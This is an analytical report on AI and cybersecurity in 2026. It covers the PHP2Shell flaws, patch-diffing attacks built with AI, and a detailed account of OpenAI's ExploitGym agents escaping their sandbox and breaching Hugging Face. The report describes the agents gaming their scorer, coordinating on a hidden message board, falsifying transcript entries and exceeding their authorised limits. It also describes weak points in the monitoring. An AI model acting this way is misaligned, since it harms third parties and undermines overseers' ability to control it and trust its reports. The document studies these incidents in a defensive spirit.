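Anthropic chose the first partners because so many others depend on their software. This was a sensible way to use a short head start, since a fix in Windows or Firefox reaches far more people than a fix in one town's water-billing system. But the world's richest technology companies therefore got the tool first, while hospitals, local governments and small firms had to wait for updates.

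Anthropic widened access in stages. It announced the 150 additional organisations on 2 June. In August it let business customers have their code scanned by Mythos 5, a later model, but gave them only the results. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access. Individual researchers with a record of finding flaws can apply for the lowest level, which covers defensive work. Only organisations can apply for the middle level, which covers authorised attacks on their own systems. The highest level is for a small group that tests power grids, flight systems and the like, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member.

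That last condition is understandable, since a model with few restrictions would be very useful to a hostile state. But it means that a power grid operator in another country may need approval from both an American company and the American government to test its defences with the best tool. Without that approval, the operator will have to use a weaker model, even if an attacker has stolen or built a stronger one.

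The maintainers of small open-source projects got the findings early but without much of the help they needed to act on them. Anthropic has tried to correct this by working with the Open Source Security Foundation's Alpha-Omega project to help maintainers sort through reports, offering eligible maintainers six months of free use of its models, and including a proposed fix with a report where it can. Somebody who knows the code still has to check that a proposed fix works and breaks nothing else. For many of these projects, paying one more maintainer would probably fix more flaws than another round of scanning.

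## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and attacks on unpatched software

About 70% of the world's websites run on the programming language PHP, including every site built with WordPress. The PHP Foundation, which pays developers to maintain the language, has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*. In October 2026 this team had to release a fix for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. News of the flaws was already spreading online.

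### Who found the flaws, and when

Accounts of the case date the discovery from 2004 to late August 2026, mostly because they describe different events. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* relays the maintainers' account, which resolves most of the discrepancies. In 2024 a developer working for the Foundation noticed signs of a problem in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory, but nobody knew how to turn it into an attack. On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began an audit with AI tools, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The security company Wiz reported another route of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported one more on 18 September.

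The weakness dates from 2024, as far as the maintainers knew, and the first working attack dates from 11 August 2026. Some reports say Wiz found its flaw in early August. UA.News' *AI finds longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early* reports that Wiz's AI agent came across the problem then, while testing something else. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* gives the year as 2004, which is probably a slip for 2024.

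Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, but a person decided where to look. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Sagi Tzadik of Wiz said the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* concludes that the flaws might have stayed harmless without AI. Leaving them alone would make sense only if attackers had no such models. Wiz's agent found its flaw by accident in an eight-hour run, so a criminal's agent could probably have found it too.

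Calif had a working attack 12 days after starting its audit. The fix took another 71 days because it required major changes to the core of PHP. Earlier attempts had stalled since 2024 because each proposed fix risked breaking existing programs or creating new problems, and the developers couldn't agree on one. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* reports that the Foundation has called this a structural failure and will now allow decisions by majority vote. AI helped the team check reports and reproduce attacks, but since July the team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

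### From the leak to the fix

The team planned to release the fix on 22 October at 14:00 UTC. Most of the times below come from the Foundation, as reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026) quotes Amazon's observations and the attack counts from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites.

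| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Somebody tries the attack on a decoy server that belongs to Amazon |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread on forums, with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score |
| 19:30 | PHP announces that a fix is coming and moves the release forward to 21 October at 14:00 |
| about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake, and copies spread after it deletes the original |
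| 21 October, about 02:00 | The earliest public attack code that Amazon later identified appears |
| about 05:00 | Cloudflare switches on rules that block the known forms of the attack |
| 07:41 | Chainguard, a security company that had received the fix in advance, publishes software that contains it |
| about 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |
| about 14:45 | Cloudflare's count reaches tens of thousands of attempts, up from thousands before the announcement |
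| about 16:00 | The count reaches hundreds of thousands |
| that night | The count reaches millions |

One early leak came from a self-employed consultant who wanted to warn other administrators. He later apologised and said his contact had told him the news was not secret, as her own contact had told her, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*.

Chainguard's early release is harder to judge. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while most users couldn't install it. Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP* reports that Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, apologised but said he had acted because attackers were already exploiting the flaws, and that others dispute this. Amazon's data partly support him, since attack code had been public for more than five hours, but they don't show that anyone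 had used it successfully against a real site.

PHP's notice gave administrators eighteen and a half hours' warning but no patch to install. The European Union's cybersecurity service advised organisations that couldn't patch to consider isolating their applications from public networks, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised taking such systems offline. Many organisations did so. The Dutch national cybersecurity agency, the Port of Rotterdam and some hospitals took down their websites, and Denmark's national platform for communication between schools and families went offline, according to Geo News' *Critical PHP flaw ‘PHP2Shell' triggers global website shutdowns as fix goes live* (2026). Britain took 32 government services offline, and Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the website that carried its advice about the flaws.

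### Millions of attempts and a handful of break-ins

Cloudflare's figures count attempts, and one person with an automated scanner can make millions. The security company Censys could see about 2.6 million servers running PHP, so a scanner that tried each of them once would make that many attempts. Check Point, another security company, reported that the flaws had "affected" 10% of organisations worldwide, according to ITWeb's *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*. This figure probably also counts attempts, because nobody has confirmed break-ins on anything near that scale.

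Three days after the fix, the Foundation had seen no successful attack. The security company Patchstack said it had confirmed several cases of active exploitation, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*. After about three weeks, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Some experts now think people overestimated the threat, since attacking a live site is harder than staging a demonstration. Other break-ins may still come to light, because an intruder who wants to steal data for months has no reason to reveal the break-in.

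The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* points out that it isn't clear whether the attackers used AI. No one outside the attack knows who tried to exploit the flaw on Amazon's decoy on 17 October or how that person learned of it. They may have heard about it through a leak or discovered it independently.

Judging by the public record so far, defenders gained more than attackers from the use of AI on PHP. They found the flaws first, and most of the damage came from their own decision to switch services off. They may have been lucky, because the hours between the leak and the fix could have been very damaging if the attack had worked as easily on ordinary websites as it did in the video.

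### How a fix can guide an attacker

When a software maker fixes a flaw, anyone can compare the old version of the program with the new one, and the changed parts tend to point to the flaw. If a program has a million lines and the fix changes 200, an attacker can start by reading those 200. The resulting attack will work on every machine that hasn't been updated, where the flaw is now an n-day.

This comparison used to be slow work for specialists, but attackers now use AI for it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. The task suits a language model better than searching for zero-days because the model has a limited amount to read, mainly the two versions and the software maker's notes. Extra computing power also helps more here than in an open-ended search because the attacker knows there is a flaw to find.

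An attacker may not even need the fix to find the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer whose own AI agents found a flaw before its fix was public, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". If this is typical, PHP's advance notice was already a hint, because it named the product and promised a critical fix, and keeping a flaw secret would work only until the first rumour of it.

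### Google's finding of 16 November

In September 2026, Google's threat researchers said they had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Two months later, they reported one by software they call exploit_agent, which they found on a server left open to the internet. The software was connected to several language models and continuously compared popular website software before and after each fix. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote an attack and launched it without human approval.

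The server held data stolen from victims, so its operator had broken into at least some systems. Records on it suggest a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Public accounts give no number of victims and no success rate. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, and it is unclear from these accounts which thefts began with an automatic attack on an unpatched flaw. Google has not named the operator. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that a comment in the configuration file is in Russian. This is weak evidence of who was behind the server, because attackers share and copy their tools.

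This is good evidence that at least one attacker has automated the whole process of turning a fix into an attack, but it isn't evidence that such systems break in more often than people do. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) also presents the threat together with an AI defence service that the company sells.

Attackers who can't build such a system can download something similar. An AI hacking kit called ARTEX appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate, and researchers counted more than 1,600 of its control panels on the internet in early November. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers used it to take the personal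 data of about 67,000 people. ARTEX has no model of its own, and attackers mostly connected it to low-cost Chinese models, an example of the access effect.

### How fast attackers and defenders move

According to the Hindustan Times, Google found that disclosures of new flaws, and of attacks built on them, nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Exploited zero-days rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026. August alone had 22. Without August, the 2026 average would be about 9.4, so that one month accounts for more than half of the increase. August may be the start of a trend, but attackers also tend to use zero-days in groups. Two of the 22 were used in a single attack on PaperCut, which offices use to manage printers.

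Most disclosed flaws never lead to an attack. Google researchers put the share that did at about 0.2% for the first half of 2026, or roughly 20 in every 10,000. If that share holds while disclosures double, the number of attacked flaws doubles too. Defenders would need to fix only the flaws that will be attacked, but they have to guess which ones those are. One flaw in a product as common as PHP can also matter more than thousands of flaws in obscure programs.

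Defenders have little time to patch the flaws that attackers do use. Researchers used AI to build working attacks on the PaperCut flaws within a day of their disclosure. Four days after the disclosure, an attacker who was probably also using AI hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the attacker went from initial access to the most powerful account on the network within minutes. Some ARTEX attackers went from choosing a target to administrator-level access in under three hours.

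A reader commenting on Schneier's post cites an even more alarming number from M-Trends, the yearly report of Google's security firm Mandiant: a mean time to exploit of minus seven days. This would mean that attackers start using a flaw, on average, a week before the fix is released. But a few very early attacks can make the mean negative even when most attacks come after the fix. If attackers start using nine flaws five days after the fix and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, although defenders had time to update for nine of the ten flaws.

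Data on how fast defenders patch is less consistent. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy to install security updates within two weeks. This figure counts policies rather than actual patching times, and some of those businesses surely miss their own deadline. India's cybersecurity agency, by contrast, asks organisations to fix actively exploited flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible.

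A simple formula shows how attack speed and patching speed combine. Let $u$ be the share of machines that never get the fix, and suppose half of the remaining unpatched machines get it every $h$ days. The share still open after $t$ days is

$$V(t) = u + (1-u)\,2^{-t/h}$$

With an invented but plausible value of 20% for $u$, this gives:

| Attack begins | Still open if $h$ is 14 days | Still open if $h$ is 1 day |
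|---|---|---|
| 1 day after the fix | 96% | 60% |
| 4 days after | 86% | 25% |
| 30 days after | 38% | 20% |

Patching fast instead of slowly protected an extra 18% of machines when attackers needed a month, and it protects an extra 61% when they attack after four days, as with PaperCut. But faster patching doesn't help the 20% of machines that never get the fix, and attackers stay ahead no matter how many flaws defenders find if $u$ is large enough, as the fixing-share extension showed earlier.

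That unfixable share could be large for PHP. Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that were no longer officially supported. Censys found that about 1.5 million of the 2.6 million servers it could see were running versions with no available fix, according to Reuters reporting cited in Vesti.bg's *Хакери атакуват на вълни*. The PHP team released emergency fixes for three unsupported versions, but only as source code that administrators have to build themselves.

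These numbers probably overstate the danger somewhat. Some Linux suppliers add security fixes to old software versions without changing the version number, so a server can look vulnerable from outside when it isn't. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that external scans misled people in both directions.

### Traces, noise and decoys

AI attackers are in some ways easier to notice than human ones. When they run unsupervised, they generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable patterns in their code. Google says attackers have also had to deal with details and targets that their models made up. But an attack that is noticed can still succeed if it ends before anyone responds. The FBI says that ARTEX may set off alarms, yet moves so fast that defenders have little time to organise.

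AI also makes extra work for defenders. In the days after the PHP fix, people posted hundreds of supposed attacks that didn't work, most of them probably written with AI. Security teams had to test these while watching for real ones.

Decoys produce fewer false alarms. A decoy is a fake server or a file of fake passwords that no honest user has a reason to access, so almost any contact with it is suspicious. In a test by the security company Horizon3, 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Snehal Antani, the company's chief executive, thinks this is because the models learned from public security data and not from data inside real company networks.

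Horizon3 sells security services, so its result needs independent confirmation. If the figures are right and each decoy worked independently, two decoys would catch about 95% of AI attackers and 60% of human ones. The real gain from a second decoy would probably be smaller, because a model that has learned to avoid one kind of fake file will probably avoid similar ones. Attackers can also train or instruct their models to watch for decoys. Antani says good deception can make AI attackers "completely obsolete", but he concedes that a capable attacker may recognise it and that organisations need other controls.

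Amazon's decoy recorded the earliest known attempted attack on PHP, four days before the fix. Amazon reported it only after the disclosure, and its wording suggests that it found the attempt by searching old records once it knew what to look for. A decoy can record an unknown attack without anyone recognising it.

Defenders also get some time because AI models still do parts of an attack badly. The security company Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten leading models in a study released in August. All ten broke into the test system, which Ensign called trivial, but at least half struggled to steal passwords and move between machines consistently. An organisation therefore has a fair chance of containing the damage if it can cut off a suspicious machine automatically, but not if it waits for somebody to read an email after the weekend.

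### Why some organisations patch late

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls organisations with old software and few security staff "trailing-edge". It argues that their neglect used to be fairly rational. An attacker has a reason to attack only if

$$q \times v > c$$

where $q$ is the chance of success, $v$ is what a success is worth and $c$ is the cost of trying. Suppose a small firm would pay a ransom of $10,000 and an attack has a 3% chance of working, so that the attacker can expect $300. If the attack takes $2,000 of a skilled person's time, nobody will bother. If software can do it for $20, the firm is worth attacking, although nothing about the firm has changed.

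The paper also argues that skilled attackers were scarce, partly because many people with the right skills preferred well-paid software jobs. Cheap computing power removes much of that limit. Trailing-edge organisations tend to spend more on security only after an attack, so many will probably learn about the change by becoming victims. Among these organisations, AI has helped attackers more than defenders.

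Organisations face obstacles to patching besides money. PHP is often built into products whose owners don't know it is there, so an organisation first has to find every copy. A small firm on a shared server has to wait for its hosting company to install the update. A hospital can take its public website down for an afternoon, but it has to plan any restart of a system that nurses use to check medication, and it has good reason to test the update first.

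Some equipment can't get a fix. In October, cyberattacks made refrigeration systems in French supermarkets fail. Danfoss, which makes the controllers, said most of those that failed were older models that no longer received updates. A controller may keep working for many years after its maker stops supporting its software, and shops have little reason to replace refrigerators that still work.

### Which remedies would help

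Automatic updates are the best remedy for phones, laptops and ordinary websites, because they remove the delay caused by people forgetting or postponing them. But they can also cause failures, as in July 2024, when a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airports. An update may also leave a flaw unfixed. After the October release, PHP advised users to switch off one feature because of a related flaw, although only an unusual setup exposes it, according to PHP's *News Archive* (2026). For most small organisations, a rare bad update is still less dangerous than running software with known flaws for weeks. A hospital might sensibly let its office computers update themselves but test updates for clinical systems on a few machines first.

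A filter in front of a website can protect it before the owner installs a fix. Cloudflare gave its PHP filtering rules to free and paying customers about nine hours before the fix came out. Attackers soon changed their requests to get around the rules, so Cloudflare now also checks the server's response, which should catch more attacks and block fewer harmless visitors. DonanımHaber's *Cloudflare, PHP açıklarına karşı koruma sağladı* notes that the company considers the rules temporary protection and still tells customers to update.

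Shorter secrecy periods are less clearly an improvement. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by Schneier, thinks AI attackers are now too fast for the way open-source projects keep new flaws secret. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* defends secrecy because it gives suppliers time to prepare protection before the fix comes out. In the PHP case, the repair took most of the 71 days, so a much shorter period would have meant announcing the flaws without a fix.

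The flaws seem to have stayed secret fairly well while about 15 people worked on the repair, though the attempt on 17 October raises some doubt. The secret got out after the companies that distribute PHP, and people who heard from them, had learned of it. Projects could therefore keep the time they need for repairs but cut the last stage, in which many outsiders know, from days to hours. OpenAI has proposed a framework that would bring AI developers, security companies and government agencies into such work, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. That could protect more users before a fix comes out, but it would also add people who might leak.

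OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access to its security tools for organisations with few resources. The tools may help them find what they need to fix, but will help less where nobody has time to install the fix or the software's maker no longer provides one.

The most practical way to protect old equipment is to make it unreachable from the internet. The confirmed PHP break-ins came mainly through administration pages that outsiders had no need to see, and closing those pages takes almost no effort. A supermarket could do the same with its refrigeration controllers by letting only computers inside the shop connect to them. This would block scanners that try every address on the internet, though an intruder who got into the shop's network some other way could still reach the controllers.

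## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could attack software, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. It ran in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a supporting service, then used login credentials that people had left exposed online. The break-in was an accident, but Hugging Face could not at first tell it from a crime.

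OpenAI had better records of this attack, including the agents' written reasoning, than most victims have of attacks on them. OpenAI still took nine days from the first breach of Hugging Face to work out that its own agents were responsible.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to write a working attack that uses the flaw. Some tasks seem to have no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

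OpenAI invited outside researchers to study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. About 95% of those later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

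Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them found a place to leave messages for the others, and three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test, but OpenAI found they accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

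OpenAI and Hugging Face describe agents looking for the answers to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had already worked out the answers they had to submit, but expected the scorer to check their records and reject an answer obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues' account is more convincing because it rests on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did to its systems.

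OpenAI wasn't using that kind of scorer. The agents could have gotten full marks by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack was pointless even as a way to cheat.

The transcripts show agents recognising that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joining because it might help the group. In July, before the transcripts came out, Forlini (2026) suggested in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents may not even have considered the attack cheating.

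### Many copies, long runs and fast work

The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rule based on training compute probably wouldn't have singled it out. Inference compute mattered more, partly because it determined how many copies of the model could run. If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an attack like this one, the chance that at least one does is about 1% with 100 agents and 86% with 20,000.

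That calculation treats the agents as independent, but they were no longer independent once they could communicate. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board. The next morning, it found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal private data. After another agent reproduced the method, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that phase took part.

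Some agents had budgets that lasted for days, which gave them time to organise. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to use the message board the more reasoning they were allowed. One agent that was running low on budget passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. While it was active, the new agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board. Agents with little budget left were persuaded to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but produce information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

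The attack was also too fast for people to follow. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, including 7,677 on Saturday 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds that day. Most of the actions failed, but each failure set the agents back little and still added to the record people had to read. At a minute per action, one person would need about seven working weeks to review them all.

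Hugging Face's weak points existed regardless of how much computing power the attackers had. One large jump in access came from a shared account that a setup error had given far too many rights, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's report by the IT firm noze. A human intruder might have found the account too, given enough time. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", as quoted in Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

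### The damage

The agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. According to a Hugging Face statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem to be connected with the tests. The agents also read records of search queries. Hugging Face found no changes to the public models, datasets or software packages that its users download.

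OpenAI's agents also got into four accounts on four outside services. Their base for the main attack was a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, but they did not breach Modal's own platform.

The agents did little harm given the access they had. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Forlini that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. A criminal with the same access could have deleted data or tampered with software that many other companies rely on.

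### What raised the alarm at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's first public account of the attack, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), credits AI with the discovery. The company uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and linking several of those alerts revealed the attack.

The company's later report is less flattering. According to noze, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them, and their priority stayed too low. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals late. The agents first extracted private data at 04:38 UTC on Saturday. Their last recorded action was about 58 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. They went from running commands on one worker to controlling machines in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

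Much of the attack had ended before anyone at Hugging Face stopped it. At about 01:30 on Sunday, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so the shutdown seems to have been luck.

Since then, Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change may help more than a better detector would, because the signals were already there on Saturday.

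### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI had several chances to catch the behaviour before the agents reached Hugging Face, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Signal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| about 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The behaviour continues in June |
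| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning the internal network | Staff trace it to the hacking test and decide that the test can go on |
| 5 July | An alert follows an outage that the agents caused | Staff find that agents had taken over an internal service, rebuild it and let testing resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual account activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigate, stop the test and find the link to Hugging Face the next day |

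The tools were working on 27 June. Staff looked at the alert, correctly traced it to ExploitGym and left the test running. The mistake was understandable, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. A monitor that looks for attacks is hard to use on such a test because permitted and dangerous behaviour look much alike.

The response on 5 July was stronger, but it addressed the flaw and not the cooperation between agents. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand the significance of the message board. Agents had a new message board within two days of the restart.

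Agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems set off the alert of 19 July, which was not directly related to Hugging Face. On 16 July, Hugging Face had announced that an unknown AI system had broken into its systems, and OpenAI, as a customer, had contacted the company to ask whether its data was safe.

People made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. No automated system at either company had access to both sets of evidence, and more computing power at one of them wouldn't have changed that.

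### Reading the records afterwards

Automated analysis helped most after the attack. Hugging Face had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The first models Hugging Face tried refused much of the work. Forlini reports that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, whose safety rules blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. Hugging Face had enough computing power, but safety rules kept it from using the models it wanted on the evidence, while the attacking agents were running with their safeguards deliberately reduced. A smaller company might not have had the machines or staff to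 switch so quickly.

In the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about \$400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, to analyse 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 transcripts. That is roughly \$300 per transcript, so examining 20,000 agents at the same rate would cost about \$6 million. Nobody studies every run this closely because it is too expensive, but a live monitor should be much cheaper, since it doesn't have to reconstruct who influenced whom.

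The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and left out important findings. They also made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of those errors, but they say people couldn't have done the job in the time available without AI.

The investigators were also cautious because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

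The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so even the raw records were not entirely reliable. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries, because OpenAI itself supplied the transcripts, but the claim and the finding may refer to different logs. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials, and they can't rule out subtler ones.

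### Detection and disclosure in other cases

Almost all of OpenAI's delay came before it understood what had happened. It told Hugging Face on the day it found the link and told the public the next day. Hugging Face published its account three days after locking the agents out.

If the reported dates are right, other incidents took longer to come to light. An agent reportedly opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, six to eleven weeks later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after finding out.

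Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had caused breaches dating back to April, and in September Google reportedly confirmed a breach from May. In both cases, at least three months passed between the first event and the disclosure. Detection may have taken less time, because a company can know about a breach for weeks before disclosing it.

METR has counted 44 incidents in which a large developer's agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count includes only incidents that somebody noticed. The typical delay before discovery probably understates the problem too, since it leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet.

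Schneier asks why the United States isn't charging OpenAI under its computer-crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The threat of charges would give developers a stronger reason to contain their agents, but it might also make them slower to admit an accident that no outsider had traced to them. A duty to report within a fixed time would reduce that delay, provided the company has noticed the incident.

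### Pauses and wider monitoring

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July and blocked the test entirely. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but six days later staff found another version still running. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model responsible and models derived from it. It also paused some training of its latest models, according to Fortune (2026).

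The main change to detection is wider use of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one AI system checks another's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or sabotage. OpenAI already did this, but mostly for agents that its staff used for programming. It now wants to monitor every use of a model with access to tools, including during training and tests.

Each concerning finding should trigger a notification within 30 minutes, and the most severe findings page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to shut down a test automatically if nobody answers.

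That rule reverses what happened on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a strong reason to stop it. It also makes false alarms disruptive. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raised a severe alert about one in 200, staff would have 100 false alerts to review. At half an hour each, that would take 50 hours, and any alert they couldn't clear in time would interrupt an experiment. OpenAI's report gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a running cost for the new monitors.

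Accurate but unimportant reports may be a larger burden than false alarms. OpenAI found that cheating increased during the training runs behind the research model, and most of it was things like looking up an answer on a public website. Sometimes a clever shortcut is what the developer wants. If a monitor reported every shortcut, most of its reports would be accurate, but the few that matter would be hard to find.

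OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after studying the attack in detail and improving its searches for exactly this behaviour, so a fairer test would be an attack the monitor's designers hadn't seen.

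### Whether monitors can keep up with agents

The case for automated monitoring is that it can grow with the number of agents being monitored. A developer that can afford another thousand agents can spend part of the budget on monitors to read their work. Fortune reports that OpenAI's agents now produce over three days' worth of research for each day of work by its human researchers. Human review doesn't grow that way, because no company will hire three reviewers for each researcher.

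Coordination at scale also leaves traces that can expose the agents. One agent's cheating may look like a harmless experiment, but 70,000 messages between agents that shouldn't be able to communicate are hard to explain innocently. A monitor that compares agents could detect the coordination even if each transcript looked ordinary, but adding more copies of a monitor that reads one transcript at a time would not reveal it.

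More computing power is less likely to fix a weakness that the monitor shares with the agents. Any monitor reading the board would also see the messages that drew in over 90% of the active agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol did tend to side with the agents whose transcripts it analysed. A monitor would not necessarily join in, since it has a different task and different instructions, but a thousand copies of a related model could all excuse the same behaviour. Most of the benefit of a second check depends on its errors being independent of the first check's errors.

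The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July suggest a partial answer. They came from security and system monitoring of network traffic, outages and account activity. This monitoring doesn't use an agent's stated reasons, so the agent's arguments can't influence it. But it also doesn't show what the agent is trying to do, so a person has to interpret the alerts, which is why staff misread the one in June. Using the two kinds of monitoring together would probably have worked better than using either alone. The 27 June network alert would have been much harder to dismiss if staff had also had a summary of what the agents were writing to each other.

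Under OpenAI's new targets, an hour could pass between the monitor's finding and a pause. At the average pace of 11 July, the agents would take 320 actions in that hour. A pause would still have come soon enough in this attack, where the agents needed almost 13 hours to spread from one worker to several clusters, but it would come too late to stop an agent from deleting a database, which can take a single command. Actions like that have to be checked before they run. OpenAI offers its customers such a check, in which a second model reviews risky steps. In preliminary tests, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the attack runs it was given. Checking every step this way slows the agents down, and OpenAI had left the check out of the tests that led to the attack.

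Prevention may take less computing than prediction or detection. In another preliminary experiment, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that its customers' agents run with. Their tendency to break into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. Such instructions need very little computing. But with tens of thousands of agents, a hundredfold drop can still leave a few that try, and in the July attack a single agent found the credentials that the others used.

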